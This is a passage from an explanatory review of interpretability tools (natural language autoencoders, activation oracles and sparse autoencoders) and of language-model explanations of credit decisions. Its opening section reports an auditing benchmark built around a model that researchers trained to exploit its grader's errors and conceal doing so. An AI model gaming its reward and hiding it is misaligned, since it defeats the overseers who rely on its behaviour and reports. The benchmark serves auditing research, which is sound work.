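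$$h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough *α*, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense, but it shows that the description captured something that affected the output.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the model that graded it, and to hide that it did so. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents using the method succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had implanted the motive. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the method clearly helped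 but still usually failed.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description of a loan file reads "The text mentions missed payments, which are why the model will refuse". The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second half improves the description's score only if it brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not missed payments caused the refusal.

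Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that a score based on closeness rather than truth would produce these results. The test also doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

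Their argument is a convincing criticism of the score, but the descriptions are still useful because auditors can check a claim independently with steering and attribution graphs. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that such checks are hardest when auditors most need them, for example when a model may have a hidden goal. A lender can check a claim more easily, by changing the income in a loan file and running the model again.

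Experiments support their concern about causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested which edits to the prompt changed it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then asked an agent to predict the effects of such edits from the transcript. Giving the agent natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

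Denamganaï tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal that a planted hint caused its answer, much like the earlier tests of stated reasoning. A simple classifier could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models tested, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A lender that relied on these descriptions could therefore miss such an influence.

### Invented details

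Descriptions often contain details that are not in the original text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that was not in the passage. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 version was accurate for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. A description of a diabetic patient's record is therefore more likely to be right about the diabetes than about which drug the patient takes.

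In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the versions that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the activation. For example, if a model had correctly inferred diabetes from a list of drugs, a description that mentioned diabetes might count as unsupported. But correct inferences like this can't account for the invented names and quotations.

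Themes are more reliable than specific claims, partly because reconstruction depends on them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But a classifier that read the activations directly was also about three times less accurate on specific facts than on the general subject. The verbalizer apparently makes up many details that are missing from the activation.

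Comparing descriptions of neighbouring tokens helps filter out these inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. They recommend looking for repeated themes and treating single details with suspicion. Repetition is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the same verbalizer writes every description and can repeat its mistakes.

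Repeated themes may also be too general to help. Denamganaï asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false accounts differed by only one or two claims. Scores ranged from 0% for unrelated evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it used the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it used the transcript. A clinician who needs to know which of two similar drugs affected a recommendation would learn more from the patient's record.

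### Training for more accurate descriptions

Better reconstruction does not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, and it rose in Lek and colleagues' own training runs. Lek and colleagues then tried a different reward, Flow-NLA. Their reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text helps remove the noise. This rewards text that rules out possible activations even if their average stays the same. On Gemma 3 12B, 61% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% for their standard version. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead rebuild the source text from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 9.3 percentage points more of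 the details than the best alternative.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly. A language model scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy against the preceding text and several possible continuations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because a description like "a text about a medical condition" is hard to get wrong. When they applied it only for the final 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, checkable claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

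Their November 2026 paper also introduced three tests closer to an auditor's work, using Qwen3-8B:

- Do the descriptions reveal something that the model can't report reliably, such as a writer's native language? The model usually guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.
- Do they show whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer? Neither the improved method nor training beyond the first 100 steps raised this score.
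- Do they reveal that the model has invented a fact because a tool was broken? Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records".

The first result could interest a bank's validators because the descriptions might reveal that a credit model had inferred an applicant's nationality from the style of a letter. The validators could then test whether that inference affected the decision.

All the scores improved in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the scores for recognising when a book was written and for describing how the model solved a mathematics problem had fallen, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for rebuilding the activation may crowd out information useful to an auditor. A bank therefore can't use the FVE alone to decide when to stop training.

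### Asking a specific question

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether it contains information about nationality. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers and found that more varied training data made the oracles better at new tasks. In one example, researchers had trained a model to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it, and an oracle revealed the word.

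A direct question is convenient for a validator, but it suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether nationality mattered could produce a plausible story about nationality whatever the activation contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle given the activations from just before a model answered A or B predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that oracles, too, did not help predict the effects of prompt edits.

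### What a long patient record would cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the computation required among the method's main limitations. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A long patient record could have 50,000 tokens, and describing all of them would produce 25 million tokens of text. The table assumes a server that writes 5,000 tokens a second by handling many requests at once.

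| What the verbalizer describes | Descriptions | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 50,000 | 25 million | 83 minutes |
| Every token, in 130 tokens each | 50,000 | 6.5 million | 22 minutes |
| One token in 20 | 2,500 | 1.25 million | 4 minutes |
| Averages of 256 tokens | 196 | 98,000 | 20 seconds |

The second row uses the average length that Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured for the released open models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They also found a way to choose which tokens to describe. On three of four datasets about hidden instructions and concealed information, describing 5% of the tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all. Their best selector mostly relied on the layout of a chat, such as where the user's message ends. A patient record has a different layout, so a hospital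 would have to train and test its own selector.

The last row uses a method from Bazzani and Mossing, who averaged the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and described the average. This worked well for information spread over a passage, such as signs of an invented fact, which became easier to find as the window widened, until it was wider than the invented passage. Averaging made it harder to find secret words, which showed up mainly at one position. It should therefore preserve a chronic illness that appears throughout a record but might lose a single mention of a penicillin allergy.

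A lender could describe just the last activation before each decision. For a million refusals a month, that would take the same server about 28 hours. At this scale, false or missing reasons are a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### Medical and financial models

Nobody seems to have published a test of natural language autoencoders on a clinical or credit model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested whether the method could detect what extra training had changed in a set of models, including versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The method did better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing techniques. These models were deliberately harmful, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately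 the method would describe a model processing patient notes or loan files.

The same study also found that an autoencoder trained for one model worked on lightly adapted versions of it. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own notes might therefore not need to train a new autoencoder. It would still have to check a sample of the claims against its own records, because the explanations could name the wrong drug or diagnosis even with a good FVE on clinical text.

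## Internal features of medical and financial models

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to medical models that work with scans, tissue slides and patient records. The features they found have helped them identify faults, such as a model's sensitivity to which scanner was used or how a question was worded. The features' labels are rarely accurate enough to explain one patient's result to a clinician. Natural language autoencoders remain untested on clinical models. In finance, almost nobody has studied the internal features of the models that make credit or fraud decisions.

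### Anatomy in CT and MRI scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 CT and MRI images to study two foundation models, BiomedParse for medical images and DINOv3 for general-purpose vision. The best autoencoder rebuilt BiomedParse's activations with an R² of 0.941. Ten internal features recovered 87.8% of the model's performance at recognising the anatomy in an image.

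Both figures are less impressive than they sound. The team also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing about medicine, and the R² still reached 0.915. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the internal features have any medical meaning. The 87.8% is the ratio of the ten internal features' AUC, about 0.80, to the full model's AUC of 0.907. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full model's. The ten features achieved 73% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

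MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google that processes both images and text, generated the labels. The team chose the 100 clearest internal features of each foundation model and gave MedGemma five images for each feature, along with details such as the body part and type of scan. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and had to pick the right label from five. It picked correctly for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, where guessing would give 20. Because the labels were based on these same images, this doesn't test whether they fit new ones. No clinician checked the labels, and the dataset excluded scans showing disease, so the results provide little evidence about labels for a diagnosis.

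DINOv3's internal features were clearer than BiomedParse's, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a specialised medical model is easier to explain. When the team used the labels to search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, BiomedParse's features led to chest images. DINOv3's features led to abdominal images, but the search didn't reliably account for age.

### Findings in chest x-rays

Microsoft's MAIRA-2 model drafts reports on chest x-rays. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label nearly all of the 16,384 internal features in a dictionary for MAIRA-2. They showed GPT-4o only the text that accompanied the x-rays because they doubted its ability to read the images. It could therefore easily mislabel a feature that responds to something in the image but not mentioned in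 the text.

The team tested each label by detection, as described earlier, and measured the result with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of examples matching the label that activate the internal feature, and *R* is the share of activating examples that match the label. Only 288 labels (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the score for random guessing. A score of 0.75 is not especially high. The labels tended to be too general, and a label vague enough to fit every example still has an F1 of 0.67 (*P* = 0.5, *R* = 1) when half the examples activate the feature.

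Some labels scored much higher, including one about placing or removing chest tubes (0.96) and one about the word "however" in reports (0.93). The "however" label may be accurate, but it describes writing style and would not help a radiologist understand a finding.

Bouzid and colleagues also tried to change the reports by pushing the model's activations along an internal feature's direction, but a hospital could not safely correct draft reports this way. A successful push would change only what the feature's label describes. Even for the best feature, this happened in 11.3% of 7,906 cases. In one report, pushing a feature labelled as notifying someone by telephone added a collapsed lung that the original report had ruled out.

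In *MEDSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) let the labelling model see the x-rays. They studied MedCLIP, a model that matches chest x-rays with reports, and used MedGemma to write and test the labels. They found 21 different labels with a detection accuracy above 70% for the internal features, compared with two for the units of MedCLIP's original output. The best label reached 82%. The higher count is partly due to size, since the dictionary has 8,192 internal features and the original output has 512 units, but the internal features also had better scores overall.

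Several labels combined a disease with a medical device, such as "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema". A validator could investigate these, because a model might recognise sick patients by their devices, much as the model in Rudin's x-ray example relied on the word "portable". The label alone doesn't show that MedCLIP does this, since patients with heart devices may simply have fluid in their lungs more often. The team says that medical experts still need to check the labels.

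### Tissue patterns and scanner effects

Laboratories prepare and scan tissue differently, and a pathology model can learn those differences along with the disease. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal features responsible in the pathology model H0-mini, using 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each with two matching images from different scanning set-ups.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on both sets of images.
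2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the internal features, and rank the features by their weights in that classifier.
3. Switch off the highest-ranked internal features.
4. Train another classifier on the rest to predict whether the cancer will return within five years.

The table shows the average AUC for predicting relapse.

| Input to the relapse classifier | Two familiar types of image | Four unfamiliar types |
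|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 internal features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 switched off | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 switched off | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and the original activations worked best on one unfamiliar type of image, which showed thinner tissue sections. Switching off 91% of the internal features did surprisingly little harm, so information about relapse must be spread widely enough for the remaining 340 to carry most of it. The internal features that best separated the scanners often responded to the same tissue in both images, so they did not respond to the scanner alone. Witte and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of information are only partly separate. They left a review by pathologists to future work.

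In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used pathologists' annotations to train features for Gleason grading, which assigns areas of prostate cancer to patterns 3, 4 or 5 according to the shape of the glands. They trained a dictionary of internal features for the pathology model UNI2-h on 4,048 biopsy slides, then adjusted it to match outlines that three pathologists had drawn on each of 812 tissue samples. This gave 69 of the 2,048 features names such as "cribriform glands", which have a sieve-like appearance. A second network used the whole dictionary to grade the tissue.

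To find out whether the grades depended on the named internal features, the team switched them off.

| Internal features switched off | Change in areas given that grade | Range for 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 3 (16 features) | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| Pattern 4 (34 features) | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| Pattern 5 (20 features) | −88% | −15% to +31% |

The random sets were the same size and were active about as often, so the large drops are good evidence that the named internal features affect the grade. But nearly half of the pattern 4 areas kept their grade, and an explanation based only on the named features would omit whatever supported the grade in those areas.

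The names also worked on new data. The map of cribriform glands had an AUC of 0.849 on biopsies from another hospital. The accuracy of five of the six maps barely changed across seven training runs, three of them with new dictionaries. The accuracy of the sixth map, for dead tissue inside the tumour, varied between 0.72 and 0.86.

The scanner still affected the grades. On slides from a Leica scanner, the system agreed with three pathologists almost as well as they agreed with each other. On images from a Hamamatsu scanner, its agreement with one of them fell from 0.80 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one biopsy, all three pathologists assigned the highest of the five grade groups, but the system assigned the fourth from the Hamamatsu image. The named internal features' typical share of the total activation in tumour areas also fell, from 38% to 31%. A hospital could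 monitor that share as a warning sign without needing a pathologist's grade.

### Why rephrasing a question changes the answer

A model may answer no when asked whether an x-ray shows a pneumothorax but yes when asked whether it shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest x-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning. Across nine models, rewording changed the answer 3% to 37% of the time.

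The researchers looked for the cause in MedGemma 4B, using 158 cases where the answer clearly changed. At layer 17 of 34, they applied an existing dictionary of 16,384 internal features from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's general-purpose Gemma models. They give Gemma 2 as the base of both the model and the dictionary, but Gemma 2 had no 4B version, and MedGemma 4B is based on Gemma 3.

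The activation of one internal feature, number 3818, often changed sharply between two wordings of the same question. It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". It was also much higher for a formal question containing the word "evidence" than for a casual one with the same word. Sadanandan and Behzadan concluded that the feature responds to formality, and that formal wording makes the model less likely to answer yes.

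They tested this by removing the change in that internal feature from the activation for the reworded question:

$$h'=h-\Delta z\,d$$

Here *h* is the activation, Δ*z* is the change in the internal feature and *d* is that feature's direction. On average, this moved the gap between the model's scores for yes and no 45% of the way back to its original value. It reversed 23 of the 158 changed answers, so formality explains only part of the problem.

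Next, they switched the internal feature off for every question and compared this with rewriting each question to fit a fixed template.

| Method | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Internal feature off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The template achieved two-thirds of the reduction with less than half the loss in accuracy, and it needs no access to the model's activations. A perfect template would make all rewordings of a question identical, so no answers would change. The remaining changes may come from different names for the same finding, which a better template could standardise. For a hospital that only wants consistent answers, rewriting the questions is the simpler solution.

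The internal feature is more useful for understanding the fault. Consistency can be misleading, because a model can give the same answer every time by ignoring the x-ray. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the x-ray with a blank image, MedGemma 27B gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for MedGemma 4B. Switching off feature 3818 made the 4B model's answers more consistent without making them less dependent on the image, since the share that stayed the same with a blank image fell to 63%.

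### Patient records and future diagnoses

Internal features can also point to signs of disease that nobody asked the model to find. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,285 internal features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using a separate foundation model for each type of data. They checked which were associated with 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. In the first group of 14,652 patients, they found 4,463 strong associations involving 397 of the features, and 74% of the associations appeared again at another site.

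An association may only reflect how ill a patient already is. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, can precede a diagnosis of liver cancer because cirrhosis causes both. After the team adjusted for age, smoking and other likely explanations, only 27% of the associations remained. The internal feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations. A clinician who saw this feature listed as a reason for a high cancer risk might wrongly conclude that the fluid itself raised the risk.

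The internal features still contained useful information. Adding ten features per diagnosis to markers from the medical literature raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774 in patients from the other groups. Nearly half of the CT features linked to later disease showed findings that radiologists had not consistently recorded. One feature was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. It seems to involve the liver and bile ducts and is promising for research, but it would be a poor explanation for a patient because the team could not say exactly what it represents.

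Models of coded patient histories have similar problems. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) report in *TRAIL-UKB* that the 7,712 internal features of a model that follows patients' diagnoses over time include both clinical patterns and artifacts of how staff recorded the data. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) found that only 21% of internal features recurred when training started from different random values. They advise treating individual features as illustrations. Zafeiriou and colleagues' maps were probably more stable because the pathologists' outlines determined what each map had to represent. The three tests in *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of heart recordings, are recurrence, reconstruction and the match with clinical concepts.

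### Explaining one patient's result

The table compares the medical studies that examined individual internal features most closely.

| Study | Model | Data | Internal features | Source of labels | Medical experts' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse and DINOv3 | 909,873 CT and MRI images | Up to 8,192 | MedGemma, from images and scan details | None |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2 | 158,555 chest x-ray cases | 16,384 | GPT-4o, from text | None reported |
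| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP | About 200,000 chest x-rays | 8,192 | MedGemma, from images | Left to future work |
| Witte and colleagues | H0-mini | 8,141 prostate samples, two images each | 3,840 | No written labels | Left to future work |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | UNI2-h | 4,048 biopsy slides and 812 outlined samples | 2,048 | Pathologists' outlines | Three pathologists per outlined sample |
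| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma 4B | 158 changed answers about x-rays | 16,384 | The researchers, from test questions | None reported |
| Holland and colleagues | One model per type of data | Scans, reports and tests from 14,652 patients | 4,285 | Automatic, by contrasting cases | A radiologist chose risk factors for one check |

Too few of the features active in a single case have reliable automatic labels. In MAIRA-2, an average of 256 internal features are active at each token. If features with labels that scored above 0.75 are as common among these as in the whole dictionary, only four or five of the 256 have such a label. A radiologist who asked why the model reported an enlarged heart would then get a few reliable labels and about 250 doubtful ones.

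A validator can work with much less reliable labels, because a label only has to suggest what to test. If a label mentions a pacemaker, the validator can compare the model's predictions for similar patients with and without pacemakers. Testing a wrong label wastes some time, whereas a wrong reason given to a clinician could affect treatment.

Zafeiriou and colleagues' system comes closest to a usable explanation for an individual patient. A pathologist could compare its map of cribriform glands with the slide, and switching off the named internal features would show how much the grade depended on them. But the method required pathologists to outline hundreds of samples, and it works only for patterns they already recognise, so it would not have found Holland and colleagues' unexplained CT feature.

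### Little evidence from finance

Payment firms and lenders already use, or could soon use, models whose activations researchers could study. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) report that a foundation model for card transactions, developed by Visa's research group, improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over systems in production. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes nuFormer, which learns from customers' transaction histories and helps predict credit defaults in a service with more than 100 million users. Nobody seems to have published a study of the internal features of these or any other transaction or credit models.

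The published work in finance mostly concerns language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) used existing dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and found an internal feature whose label describes credit or financial risk. The label came from asking the model to describe the feature. This suggests that Gemma represents the concept of credit risk, but not that it would use that feature to judge a borrower. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) selected internal features from transcripts of company earnings calls to predict when profits would differ from forecasts. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also applied sparse autoencoders to a language model. Other finance studies listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) cover trading strategies, sentiment and invented facts. None of these tasks involves explaining a decision to a customer.

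Medicine probably has more evidence than finance because researchers can download large collections of x-rays, scans and slides, as well as the models trained on them. Banks and payment firms rarely share customers' transactions, and many of their models are tree ensembles, which have no activations. A pathologist can also outline a gland on a slide, while a fraud analyst has no equally visible pattern to mark in a list of card payments.

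The best evidence from live use comes from e-commerce. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses and other personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, an autoencoder converts the model's activations into 32,768 internal features, and a random forest uses these features to classify each token. The detector's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same language model to find the data. It also cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models with comparable accuracy. A smaller model trained for the task found at least as much of the personal data, so the internal features were not essential for accuracy.

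Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the internal features behind the detector are easy to interpret, but it doesn't report their labels or any test of those labels. The deployment therefore shows that internal features can be fast and cheap enough for live use, but not that they can explain decisions. A payment firm that built a similar fraud detector could use the exact methods for tree ensembles to calculate how much each internal feature contributed to an alert. It would still have to test the labels before showing them to an analyst, because a wrong label would give the analyst a wrong reason for the alert even if the contribution was calculated exactly.

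## Turning contribution scores into written reasons

Input variables such as income and debt already have names, unlike a model's internal features, whose labels people have to guess. But few applicants can use a contribution score of +0.12, so researchers have started giving the scores to language models, which write out the reasons in sentences. These explanations read well even when they contradict the scores, so a lender has to check them.

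### From scores to sentences

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested a typical version of this method, which has five steps.

1. A model predicts an applicant's risk, and the lender refuses the application if the risk is above a threshold.
2. TreeSHAP calculates the contribution scores.
3. A program selects the three largest scores, whether they raised or lowered the risk.
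4. The program puts them into a prompt with the applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants, the predicted risk and the threshold.
5. A language model writes an explanation of up to 250 words.

One German applicant had a predicted risk of 70%, against a threshold of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the main reason for the refusal was the loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of about 18 months for approved applicants. It correctly wrote that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour. It also advised asking for a term closer to 18 months, but contribution scores don't show whether that would have brought the risk below 25%. The lender would have to rerun the risk model with the shorter term to find out.

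The older alternative is a table of reason codes, which pairs each input variable with a fixed phrase. A program picks the variables that raised the risk most and prints their phrases, such as "length of loan". It can't misstate whether a variable raised or lowered the risk, or make up a number, and a lawyer has to approve each phrase only once. The resulting list is detailed enough for Regulation B but probably falls short of the intelligible explanation that the EU's Court of Justice requires. A lender could get closer with fixed sentences that have blanks for the applicant's figures.

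A language model can connect several facts and adapt the wording to the case. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay readers preferred such texts to the raw scores, but this preference doesn't show that the texts help readers make better decisions.

### Checking sign, rank and value

Researchers compare a text with the scores in three ways. They check whether each variable moved the prediction in the stated direction (the sign check), whether the text puts the variables in the right order of importance (the rank check), and whether it gives the applicant's figures correctly (the value check).

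Suppose a lender sends this refusal: "We refused your application mainly because your debts equal 45% of your income. The 60-month term you asked for also raised your risk. Finally, you have been in your job for only two years, which counted against you."

| Input variable | Applicant's value | Contribution score | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 45% of income | +0.18 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
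| Loan term | 60 months | +0.09 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Time in job | 2 years | −0.05 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

The two years in the job lowered the predicted risk. The sentence sounds sensible, so a loan officer who saw only the letter would have no reason to question it.

For each check, Van den Bulck and colleagues calculate an accuracy:

$$A=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\mathbf{1}\bigl[x_j=x_j^{*}\bigr]$$

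*M* is the set of top variables for which the text gives a sign, rank or value, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the sign, rank or value it gives, and *x<sub>j</sub>*\* is the correct one. The letter's sign accuracy is 2/3, and its rank and value accuracy are both 100%. If it had also swapped debt and the loan term, its rank accuracy would have dropped to 1/3, because one swap gives two of the three variables the wrong rank.

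A vague text can score well on these measures. If the letter described the debts as "high" without giving a figure, the value check would exclude debt from *M*, and accuracy would still be 100%. A lender therefore also needs to check that the text mentions every important variable and gives the figures an applicant needs to spot a mistake in their record.

### A refusal with its reasons reversed

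*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, from August 2026, audited a system trained on 32,581 loan applications. The system averaged SHAP and LIME scores and gave the top four to phi-2, a language model from 2023 with 2.7 billion parameters. The team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt gives the same text.

In the audited case, a 34-year-old earning $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% risk of default.

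| Input variable | Score | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Venture as the purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text correctly gave the applicant's housing status as a reason for the high risk, but it reversed the effects of the other three factors it named. One of these, age, was not among the four scores in the prompt. The text also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score. The prompt clearly marked each score as increasing or decreasing risk, but that was not enough to prevent the errors.

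This is one audited case with a small, old model, and the team points out that it gives no failure rate. It does show that a text can be the same on every run and still be wrong.

The scores behind the text were also questionable. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important variables, but the rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few variables (p = 0.18). LIME's top variable ranked eleventh in SHAP. Averaging rankings that differ this much produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

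The team also links the reversed signs to income raising the risk for about half of applicants and lowering it for the rest. I find this less convincing, because a variable can affect people differently and still have a clear effect on each of them. A more likely cause is the team's other suggestion, that phi-2's output reflected common beliefs about credit, such as that business ventures are risky, instead of the scores.

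### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five newer models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. These covered German loan applications, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students. The table shows average accuracies in per cent, with sign accuracy for the loan applications in the last column.

| Model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, loans only |
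|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

All five models copied figures fairly reliably, but the two small ones made many more mistakes about direction. Even 98% accuracy on direction is not very high for a large lender. If each letter explains three variables, 100 letters would contain about six wrong signs, spread over two to six letters. A lender with a million refusals a month would therefore send 20,000 to 60,000 letters with a reversed reason. Stronger models were already available when the team generated the texts in October 2026, so a lender may be able to do better now.

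In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call these errors plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In the German data, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. The two small models presented 51% to 59% of favourable variables as reasons for refusal, compared with 3% for Claude. An applicant who believed such a letter might spend months changing something that had counted in their favour.

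Some of the errors come from the third step of the method. For a third of the school pupils, all three of the largest scores had lowered the predicted risk of failing. These pupils still got the unfavourable decision because the threshold was only 10%. The prompt asked the language model to explain that decision, but none of the scores in the prompt supported it. Both Mistral models described strengths as weaknesses. One text stated that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past", although the pupil had never failed a class. A lender can avoid this problem by selecting the largest scores that raised the risk, as a program for reason codes does.

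### Errors that fall unevenly

A language model can ignore a person's sex and still give women worse explanations. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 texts. About half of the women had that much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the most important variable the right sign for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

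To find the cause, the researchers changed only the personal attributes in the prompt. Relabelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their explanations, from 34% to 32%. The errors came from the employees' other details, so hiding age or sex from the language model would not have removed these errors.

The study found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between social groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved the more faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, but their explanations still differed between groups in other ways. When the prompt included race, Claude's explanations for 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure to 10%. These statements used up part of the 250-word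 limit, so the explanations for non-white applicants covered 15% of the variables outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left race out. GPT-4.1's explanations were less positive in tone about boys than about girls.

Leaving such attributes out of the prompt mostly solved these problems. Claude and GPT-4.1 then showed no significant differences between groups, though with only 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller ones. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, invented more employee details without these attributes, so a lender using a weaker model has less reason for confidence.

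### Sending the text back for correction

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that checks and corrects each text. A language model lists the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each variable. A simple rule compares this list with the SHAP scores and the applicant's data. If anything differs, the writing model is told about the error and revises the text.

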